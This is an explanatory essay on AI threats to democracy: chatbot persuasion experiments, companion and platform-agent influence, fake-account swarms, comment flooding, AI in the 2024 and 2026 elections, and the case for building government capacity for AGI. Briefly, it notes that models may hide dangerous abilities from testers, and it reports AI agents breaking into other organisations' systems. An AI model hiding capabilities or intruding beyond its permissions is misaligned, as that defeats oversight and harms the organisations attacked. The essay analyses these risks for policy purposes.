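### Protection that concentrates power

Measures against a coup could also concentrate power. Closer government control of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but it would give more influence over AI to the head of state, whom Forethought also considers a potential coup leader. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups*, a reader describes a "cynical world" in which leaders respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that any coup would be carried out by their own side. The commenter doesn't endorse this prediction, but a president could behave that way simply because he trusts his friends more than his opponents.

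Merging the leading companies into one national project raises the same problem. A single project could be easier to protect from foreign spies and face less pressure to cut corners on safety. But no independent developer would be left with the skill to inspect its models, and every government agency would depend on the same systems. Forethought therefore opposes such a project unless other dangers make it necessary. If one goes ahead, Forethought wants it overseen by legislators from all the main parties, courts and ideally allied countries. It also recommends sharing the most useful capabilities widely, which would make a coup harder, but sharing dangerous ones too freely could help terrorists and hostile states.

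Even an AI system that refused unlawful orders would not settle who decides what is lawful. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports the general idea of training government systems to follow the law and not just instructions. But in a constitutional crisis, the president and the legislature may each claim that the law is on their side. Developers could train the systems to accept whatever a court said, but judges could then rule that they themselves control the government, and the systems would enforce a ruling that soldiers today would ignore.

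## Influence over what citizens believe and what officials hear

People need to know what is happening and what others think of it before they can strike against a government or refuse to join a coup. Officials need to know what citizens want between elections. AI could distort this information without anyone seizing power. Chatbots can persuade people one at a time, many fake accounts can mislead them about what everyone else believes, and machine-written letters can keep officials from noticing the real ones citizens send.

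Researchers have measured AI persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Warnings about artificial crowds are still largely forecasts, and the best-documented flooding of a government consultation happened before modern chatbots existed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults hold more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points.

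A model's size and its information about each voter mattered less to persuasion than people often fear. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, and giving it information about the person added 0.4. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the final stage, differed by 3.5 points. Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

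Hackenburg and his colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, the same as an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign agency with modest computing power could therefore get much of the persuasive power of a frontier developer's model.

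The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the more they made, the more they got wrong. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the more persuasive GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions emphasised facts. The errors don't seem to have helped, because a model told to invent information persuaded people no better. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth.

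The effect of conversation itself is less certain. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that in the United States, neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Preferences between candidates are probably harder to move than opinions on policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu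 and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinion moved by more than ten points, perhaps because fewer people had made up their minds.

The chatbots had instructions to stay factual, but they made more inaccurate claims in support of right-leaning candidates than left-leaning ones in every country Lin's team studied, including Canada and Poland. A model can therefore treat two parties unequally even if nobody intends it to.

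### AI against champion debaters

An AI that only matched an average person would make persuasion cheaper but no more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared frontier models with increasingly skilled people, including 56 debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

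| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Across the experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

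The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It might therefore lose much of its lead in spoken conversation, because listeners can't take in words that fast.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

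Most of these effects faded. By a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, as was any effect on a new donation.

### Why an election is a harder test

Participants in these studies were paid to take part, and a typical debate with the AI lasted 14 minutes. A campaign can't pay voters to listen, and the people most willing to discuss politics with its chatbot may already support it. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but they heard from only one side, whereas voters also hear from the other party, their families and the news.

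Suppose five million people vote. A campaign's chatbot has a proper conversation with 100,000 of them and persuades 3% of those to switch from a rival campaign. That moves 3,000 votes and changes the margin by 6,000, or 0.12% of the total. This could decide a very close election, but a rival with an equally good chatbot might win most of those votes back. To have a larger effect, the campaign would need many more people willing to talk to its chatbot, and the experiments can't show whether it would find them.

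When rival campaigns use chatbots from the same company, their competition offers no protection against manipulation by that company. Hackenburg and Wagner's team warn that an AI company could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. It could also make a model argue slightly less well for one party. Each campaign would see only its own chatbot's conversations, so neither would easily notice the difference.

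### Companions and platform-owned agents

Lazar and Cuéllar think earlier persuasive technologies, including targeted advertising, mostly worked less well than their makers hoped because they communicated in only one direction. People change their beliefs more readily for someone they trust and whose approval they want. Winning that trust used to take too much human time to do with millions of people. AI companions, chatbots designed to be a user's friend or partner, could win it at almost no cost.

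A political group could use an AI companion that poses as a human friend, either letting it run the whole relationship or stepping in at decisive moments. The group could also take over a relationship that began honestly. For example, a widower might have talked to a companion every evening for two years, knowing that it is a machine. A billionaire who wants lower taxes then buys the company and changes the companion's instructions. It still asks about the widower's knee, but now it sometimes mentions how badly the local hospital has been run since the last election. He can't see the new instructions, so he has no reason to suspect anything.

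Lazar and Cuéllar admit that nobody knows whether companions would be as good at manipulation as this suggests. A realistic test would be hard to design and possibly very unethical. They also note that radio, television and the internet all caused panics about brainwashing. But people have grown attached even to very simple chatbots. The effects in the 2026 experiments also faded, so lasting influence would seem to require repeated conversations. Companions have these every day, which makes them more worrying. Nobody has yet tested whether repetition keeps an opinion changed, though, and users may tire of a companion that keeps returning to politics.

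An AI agent can influence people without befriending them if it is their main way of getting information. Lazar and Cuéllar expect people to reach most digital services through agents, probably owned by the big platforms. A search engine chooses which pages to list, but an agent could also read the pages, summarise them and decide which messages deserve attention.

Suppose a voter asks such an agent to compare two tax plans. The agent could favor one plan while saying only accurate things, by beginning with what the other plan costs and what the favored plan pays for. A newspaper might publish a better comparison, but the voter would see it only if the agent brought it up. The agent's owner would have this influence over every user at once, without having to persuade anyone to sit through a political argument.

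Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that the danger would be much smaller if people could easily switch between competing agents, but they doubt that competition would last without deliberate support. People might also have little reason to switch. If an AGI gave them excellent advice about their health and money, they would come to trust it, and its owner could use that trust in politics. They would also find it difficult to check the agent's summary of events they had heard about nowhere else.

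### Artificial crowds

People also form opinions by watching what others seem to think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) describes how AI could fake those other people. A malicious swarm is a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their wording, and adjust to people's reactions. It works across several platforms with little human supervision.

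Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text at the same time, which is how platforms caught many of them. A swarm's accounts could have different habits and slang. An account could spend months discussing fishing before mentioning an election. If members of a fishing forum, a parents' group and a veterans' page all seemed to reach the same conclusion independently, a reader could easily assume it was widely held.

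Part of the harm is to the public's collective judgement. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if they all copy one source that is itself right 60% of the time. Real voters are never fully independent, but a swarm would make them less so while appearing to add more voices.

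A swarm could also drive a journalist or candidate out of public life with abuse that seemed to come from thousands of strangers. Some operators might welcome exposure, because once people know that swarms exist, they may dismiss real opponents as bots.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. Earlier operations give reason for doubt. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that campaign by hand, and that AI could remove the resulting limits on speed and cost. But AI would not automatically solve the problem of reach, because artificial accounts could end up mostly reading one another's posts.

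A small operation in 2026 tried a cheaper way to reach readers, which was to get fabricated stories published by existing news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. They tried to place almost 100 stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. People directed the operation, so it was not a swarm. OpenAI was able to detect and stop it because the operatives used OpenAI's own service. It would not have had the same view of a model running on their own computers.

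### Flooding the channels to government

Elections give officials little detail about what citizens want, so governments also invite comments on proposed rules, and legislators read letters from constituents. These channels work partly because writing takes effort. A thousand different letters about a bus route suggest that many people care about it, but only if a thousand people wrote them.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. It received more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of which were fake, according to a 2021 report by New York's attorney general. About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal funded by large broadband companies. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters for it, but used people's names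 without their consent. A 19-year-old student submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting the rules, under names and addresses that his software generated.

Reading 22 million comments at one minute each would take about 180 full-time employees a year. But many of the fakes used the same few texts, so software could group them. American agencies also don't decide rules by counting comments. They have to respond to significant points, whether one person or a million people raise them. The commission repealed the rules, but there is no good evidence that the fake comments caused the repeal.

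AI could defeat that protection by writing a million comments that each make a different, plausible point. An agency that ignored them might miss a serious objection and lose in court, while one that considered them all might never finish the rule. A company could use this tactic to delay a safety regulation without convincing anyone that the public opposed it.

A field experiment by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner suggests that officials would struggle to recognise machine-written mail. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. On average, the reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower. This shows that machine-written letters could take up time meant for constituents, but not that they change legislators'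 minds, since staff may send the same courteous answer to everyone.

Legislators who learned of this might ignore email and rely on people they already know, such as donors and lobbyists. Ordinary citizens would then lose influence even if no fake letter changed a vote. Officials could instead have AI sort and summarise the letters, but whoever controlled the summaries would strongly influence what the officials heard. A large volume of letters does not prove fraud, because AI also helps people with real complaints who write poorly or have little time. AI agents acting for citizens could greatly increase the number of genuine letters.

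### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), it was supposed to be the "first AI election". In one incident that January, an automated call imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, though he still won it easily.

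The expected flood of AI election misinformation did not come. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections, though it had an interest in reporting a low figure. These findings don't rule out small effects or undetected covert accounts.

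By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had counted 33 ads made or altered with AI by May, 48% of which disclosed the use of AI (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By early September it had found at least 164, which cost just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The final estimate of spending was at least $187 million, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans (KPBS, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). These are minimum figures, because many states do not require campaigns to label such ads.

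The claim that the ads didn't sway voters is the opinion of campaign strategists, not a measured result. Many of the Republicans the ads supported lost, but candidates who expect to lose may be more willing to experiment. Ken Paxton's results in Texas don't show what effect the ads had either. He won the Republican Senate primary after an AI-generated ad supporting him showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat. He then lost after his campaign and supporters made several deepfake ads about the Democrat James Talarico.

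The midterm ads are also weak evidence about the kind of AI that did best in the experiments, because they were one-way videos, often deliberately absurd, much like traditional television ads. Campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and Wagner's team, but nobody has published a good measurement of how those conversations affected the midterms.

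After the midterms, about 61% of Americans said they were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, KPBS reports. Chatbots are of limited help to people who want to check whether something is a deepfake. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, which Ahmed helped to run, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. If a defeated candidate blamed deepfakes for the result, many people would therefore be ready to believe the claim, and few of them could easily check it.

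## The argument that governing today's AI builds capacity for AGI

To check an army's AI for hidden loyalties, or to find out whether a popular chatbot favours one party, a government would need skilled people, access to the models and a legal right to act on what it found. Several writers argue that governments should acquire these by governing the AI systems that exist now, because the work builds institutional capacity that AGI will require. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

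1. AGI may arrive within the period for which governments plan.
2. Governing it will take expertise, information, legal powers and trust between the bodies involved.
3. These take years to build.
4. Governments may have less warning than that.
5. Work on sub-AGI systems builds much of what they will need.
6. Governments should therefore start now.

Lead time is how long it takes to build a capacity, and warning time is how long a government has between clear evidence of a danger and the moment it must act. Suppose a country wants an office that can test frontier models. Passing the law takes eighteen months, hiring takes another eighteen, and the staff need two years of practice before anyone should rely on their findings, so the lead time is five years. If clear evidence of danger comes three years before the country must act, an office started that day will be ready two years late.

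The premises about AGI's arrival, lead time, warning time and the value of experience are empirical, though only lead time is easy to check against past cases. The premise about what governing AGI will require is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about how much governments should do. The conclusion also depends on values, because people differ on how much they would give up for protection against something that may never happen.

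In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) find it plausible, with substantial uncertainty, that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. By the loosest definitions, it already exists. Many governments plan pensions and power stations further ahead than this forecast, but they often plan for emergencies over much shorter periods. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. A danger that takes five years to prepare for would enter such an assessment at least three years too late.

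### Joining near-term and long-term concerns

The idea that work on today's AI also helps with later AI grew out of a dispute among researchers. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists thought that worry about superintelligence distracted people from real problems such as biased software, while some futurists thought superintelligence mattered far more than any other problem. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake, partly because policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect what happens much later.

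Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things: how advanced an AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The same system can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, a system that exists today may change what people expect of privacy for generations.

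Prunkl and Whittlestone also separated disagreements about values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future people, from disagreements about facts. The factual ones include how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can do useful work on systems that don't exist yet. The two authors quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The capacity argument is partly an answer to Ng, because officials who learn to test today's models are working on something that exists.

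Another proposal, *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the legal notion of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. A civil rights group might want companies to report AI failures because AI systems can wrongly deny people benefits, and a researcher who fears AGI might want the same reports as practice for handling worse failures. They could campaign together for a reporting law, but they might disagree later, when an office with ten investigators has to choose which reports to follow up.

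*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) recommended that governments build their own systems for measuring what AI can do and how it affects society, and keep the main datasets and search tools in public hands. One reason was that governments could reuse this infrastructure for other purposes as their concerns changed.

In *Before AGI arrives*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Sucha (2025) adds a deadline of about 2030 for democracies to establish effective governance. He warns that failure could mean permanent democratic disempowerment. He estimates that private companies control 85–90% of the computing resources and talent in AI, and calls for public investment of €5 billion a year. A deadline attracts attention, but it also ties the case to a forecast, and if 2030 passed without AGI, sceptics would have a good reason to ignore the next deadline.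 *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that sound public governance can't depend on a single forecast of progress up to 2030.

### Radical optionality

The fullest version of the argument tries to do without such a forecast. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now while rapidly building the capacity to regulate advanced AI if they need to. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI. (Charlie Bullock is a different person from the Bullock who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.)

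They write about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes an effect on the world, whereas AGI describes an ability, but most of their reasoning applies to both. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Its abilities, benefits and risks, and the best way to govern it, are all profoundly uncertain.
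- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Proponents favor building capacity instead of writing detailed rules because a government can't know what it will eventually need. It might need a licensing system, an emergency order against one dangerous model, or nothing at all. Choosing well among these options would require people who understand the models.

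Proponents of this argument support their claim that governments need lead time mainly by listing what governments would have to do, such as recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers. They don't estimate how many years each would take. Governments can sometimes move much faster in an emergency. Britain authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But Britain already had a medicines regulator with experienced staff who knew how to judge a clinical trial. A government that first had to found a regulator would have taken much longer, so the example supports preparing early more than it supports waiting.

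Winter and Bullock also expect institutions to react late because people find exponential growth hard to accept. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, a rate that doubles its size about every three years.

The plan is "radical" because of how much governments would spend on it. In the published version, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 456*, governments should be willing to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital". An earlier draft had "almost unlimited". According to that draft, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth paying for many times over, given what is at stake.

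### Neither the market nor precaution

Supporters of "permissionless innovation", such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, want governments only to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view. They think governments have often regulated new technologies badly, and that excessive rules on nuclear power caused deaths by keeping dirtier fuels in use.

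They object that people who would leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI became important enough in war, the government would step in whatever its economic philosophy, and an unprepared government would probably do so harshly and incompetently. Even companies that dislike regulation therefore have a reason to want competent regulators.

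The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its promoters prove it safe. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody could prove transformative AI safe in advance, so the principle would ban it indefinitely. They add that a ban can also do harm, since AI might prevent a pandemic or a war, and authoritarian states would continue their research. They object less to milder versions that weigh the harm from acting against the harm from not acting. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), Winter and Bullock raise a more practical worry about the European approach, that a government may pass rules it lacks the expertise to enforce.

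They are also sceptical of rules that depend on predicting how a technology will develop. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the spread of personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. They admit that their own plan also depends on predictions, such as that AI will matter to national security, but these are less likely to fail completely because they are broader.

They also argue that people who want stricter rules should back capacity-building while they campaign for more, because a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This assumes that the smaller reform doesn't use up the political will for the larger one, but legislators who have just passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

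### What governments would build

Most of Winter and Bullock's measures would give government information. Transparency rules would make companies publish facts about their models, so that academics and journalists could examine this information too. Reporting rules would make companies give more sensitive facts to an agency in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, which the government later abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

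Whistleblower protection would cover employees who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal but could have done great harm.

Agencies would also need secure ways to share their findings with one another and with allied governments. Winter and Bullock want governments to test models themselves and to support independent testers, partly because agencies get better at testing through practice.

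They consider hiring to be the most important measure. Governments should employ more experts than current rules require, so that they have some in reserve, and might also keep a list of people in private companies to call in during an emergency. Pay is a serious obstacle. Bullock (2026), in a later restatement of the plan, notes that Meta's recent offers to AI researchers reached ten figures. Governments can't match that, so he proposes that they at least remove hiring delays.

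Another measure is to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government has little control over how people use a model once a foreign state has stolen a copy. It could publish security standards and make them a condition of public contracts. Officials may know more than the companies about this kind of security, because the US government has run a system for protecting classified information for decades.

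Legislators could also write "if-then" rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. They could let agencies define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have lowered the threshold much faster than the legislature.

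Winter and Bullock also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress writes its own rules. Congress passes few laws, only 27 in 2023 by their count, so such a ban would be hard to undo and could leave the country with no rules for years.

### Four objections

Winter and Bullock answer four objections to their plan, including the objection that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. They reply that the powers to hire experts and collect reports don't lend themselves to serious abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark, who works at Anthropic, supports all their recommendations but doubts this reply. He thinks a sufficiently motivated government can usually turn a power into something more forceful than its drafters imagined. Bullock later conceded that he couldn't promise the new powers would never be abused.

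Another objection is that letting an agency skip public consultation so it can change its rules quickly takes away a chance for citizens to influence them, which weakens democratic legitimacy. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and public control can conflict, but reply that an unprepared government may act much less democratically in a crisis. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, expects the US government to take over AGI development in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. If the public learned of the problem earlier, it would have more time to choose an alternative.

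A government might also use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They think the US government appears to have abused its powers in its dispute with Anthropic, though it might need the same powers in a real emergency. They suggest that legislatures forbid officials from using AI systems that fail tests of whether the systems refuse illegal orders.

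This is the most serious objection for anyone worried about democracy, and their reply to it is weakest when the threat comes from the head of government. They rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but the White House can't be trusted to provide that oversight if it is trying to seize power. A commenter on Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If a president can do this to an agency's leaders, the agency may keep its expertise only while its findings suit him.

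The last objection is that private bodies could do the work better. In some proposals, including one that Clark co-wrote, companies would choose among private regulators licensed by the state. Winter and Bullock like the idea but reply that a government office would need enough expertise to tell good regulators from bad ones. Private bodies also can't force a company to obey a standard it has rejected.

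### When building early is worth the cost

The case for building now can be put as a simple rule. A government should build early if

Preparing governance in advance is worth the cost if the expected loss it averts is greater than that cost. The expected loss averted is the chance of AGI in the period, multiplied by the chance that warning time is shorter than lead time, the size of the loss, and the share of the loss that preparation would avert.

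Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI is 0.2, the chance of too little warning is 0.5, the loss would be 100, and early preparation would avert 0.3 of that loss. The expected benefit of preparing early is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.3 = 3. If early preparation uses resources worth 2, the government should prepare now. If the chance of AGI is only 0.1, the expected benefit falls to 1.5 and the government should wait.

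| Invented case | Chance of AGI | Chance of too little warning | Loss | Share averted | Benefit | Better choice at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 3.0 | Build |
| AGI less likely | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Longer warning | 0.2 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Experience carries over badly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Wait |
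| AGI less likely but far more harmful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.3 | 7.5 | Build |

Nobody knows the real numbers, and a large enough loss can decide the answer whatever the other numbers are. Someone who regards the permanent end of democracy as an almost unlimited loss will always decide to build. Winter and Bullock reach their view on spending in roughly this way, but the reasoning is too permissive, since it would justify almost any measure with a small chance of helping. Even with unlimited money, governments would have few AI experts and limited political attention, and whatever they used on a useless measure would not be available for a good one.

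The rule also leaves out harm that the new capacity might cause. In the starting case, a 2% chance that it helped someone cause the same loss of 100 would reduce the benefit by 2, to 1, making waiting the better choice. A government that doubts its successors therefore has reason to prefer measures that are hard to abuse, even if they are less effective.

However, the rule counts only benefits that depend on AGI. Officials who understand AI can also catch faulty welfare systems and avoid bad contracts. If these everyday benefits were worth 1, the total at a 0.1 chance of AGI would be 2.5, and building capacity would again be the better choice. The case for building it early is strongest where the work would almost be worth doing without AGI.

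Governments can also build some capacity now and leave the rest until later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* separates preparations that can wait from those that can't, and recommends an early start on designing institutions for new areas of governance. A government could apply this distinction to each measure. A reporting law is cheap and takes time to pass, so there is little reason to delay it. A large inspection force is expensive, but a government could cut the lead time at much lower cost by first hiring a small team to plan it.

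### Whether experience with weaker AI carries over

Winter and Bullock don't list the assumption that capacity will transfer to AGI, but they rely on it whenever they say an agency will learn by handling reports or running tests now. If AGI were so different that this experience was useless, the share of the loss averted would be close to zero.

Some parts of institutional capacity depend little on how an AI system works. An official's security clearance, legal right to enter a laboratory and contact details for the person in charge will still be useful when models are stronger. Technical knowledge becomes outdated faster, and the main tools of AI governance differ in how much they depend on it.

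The argument is strongest for reporting requirements, because a duty to tell the government about a serious accident, or about a powerful model in use inside a company, makes sense however capable AI becomes. Officials would also have learned what a normal report looks like, which would help them notice an unusual one. But a company can report only what it knows, and Winter and Bullock note that developers may at first be unaware of some of their models' abilities. If AI systems came to do most of the research, fewer employees would understand it well enough to report a danger.

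Control of computing hardware also remains fairly effective, because even a very capable model has to run on chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. It becomes less effective as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 8,000 chips today will take 1,000 in three years. A regulator who watched only the largest data centres would still see the newest models, but would lose track of older abilities as they spread to owners with fewer chips.

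Testing is less dependable because its results become harder to interpret as models become more capable, although running a test securely and dealing with a reluctant company are lasting skills. Testers know a model can do something dangerous if it does so in a test, but if it doesn't, they may have asked the wrong question, or the model may be hiding what it can do. A more capable model could hide it better. The testers may also struggle to judge work that is better than their own.

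Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is probably least effective against the largest dangers. It applies after harm has occurred, and it works if the victim can show who caused the harm and the defendant can afford to pay. A company that expects to be sued over a chatbot's medical advice has good reason to improve it. But when AI agents from several companies contribute to a failure, it is much harder to show which of them caused it. Bullock mentions a proposal by Gabriel Weil for compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which victims needn't prove that a company was careless. They would still have to prove that its system caused the harm, and damages would not help after a successful coup, when the people who carried it out might control the courts.

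### Thalidomide and Three Mile Island

Regulators in other fields have faced dangers unlike those they had learned from. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. In September 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had helped investigate the 1937 poisonings as a student, and had later found that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine the way adult rabbits could.

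Kelsey thought the evidence for thalidomide's safety was poor. She kept asking for more, and eventually asked about its effects in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed some 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where it had reached patients only through doctors' trials. The legal power to hold up a sale and the habit of asking what a company had not tested were useful against both a poisonous solvent and a drug that damages embryos, though the two problems are very different.

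American nuclear regulators, by contrast, had concentrated for years on the sudden break of a reactor's largest cooling pipe, an accident so fast that automatic equipment would have to deal with it. In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape slowly. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that people had been so preoccupied with large breaks that they paid too little attention to smaller ones, which were more likely and depended more on what the operators did. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

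The drug agency's early experience gave it a general power and staff who asked open questions. The nuclear regulators had learned a lot about one accident and came to treat it as the one that mattered. An AI office could make the same mistake if it spent years measuring whether chatbots help people build weapons. Its staff would know how to test a model securely, which would help them find hidden loyalties. They would not have learned how to check whether a benefits agency could still pay claims with its AI switched off, or whether the tax service was using its systems against the opposition. Auditors, judges and legislators' staff would need to practice those checks themselves, especially if the AI office answered to the president they had to investigate.

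## What the institutions built so far did in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Several governments already had offices or laws for frontier AI, so the break-ins tested part of the argument that governing sub-AGI systems builds useful capacity. If that argument is right, the responsible bodies should have learned of the problem early, understood it, and made the companies respond. By December, no government body had done all three.

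### Powers and starting dates

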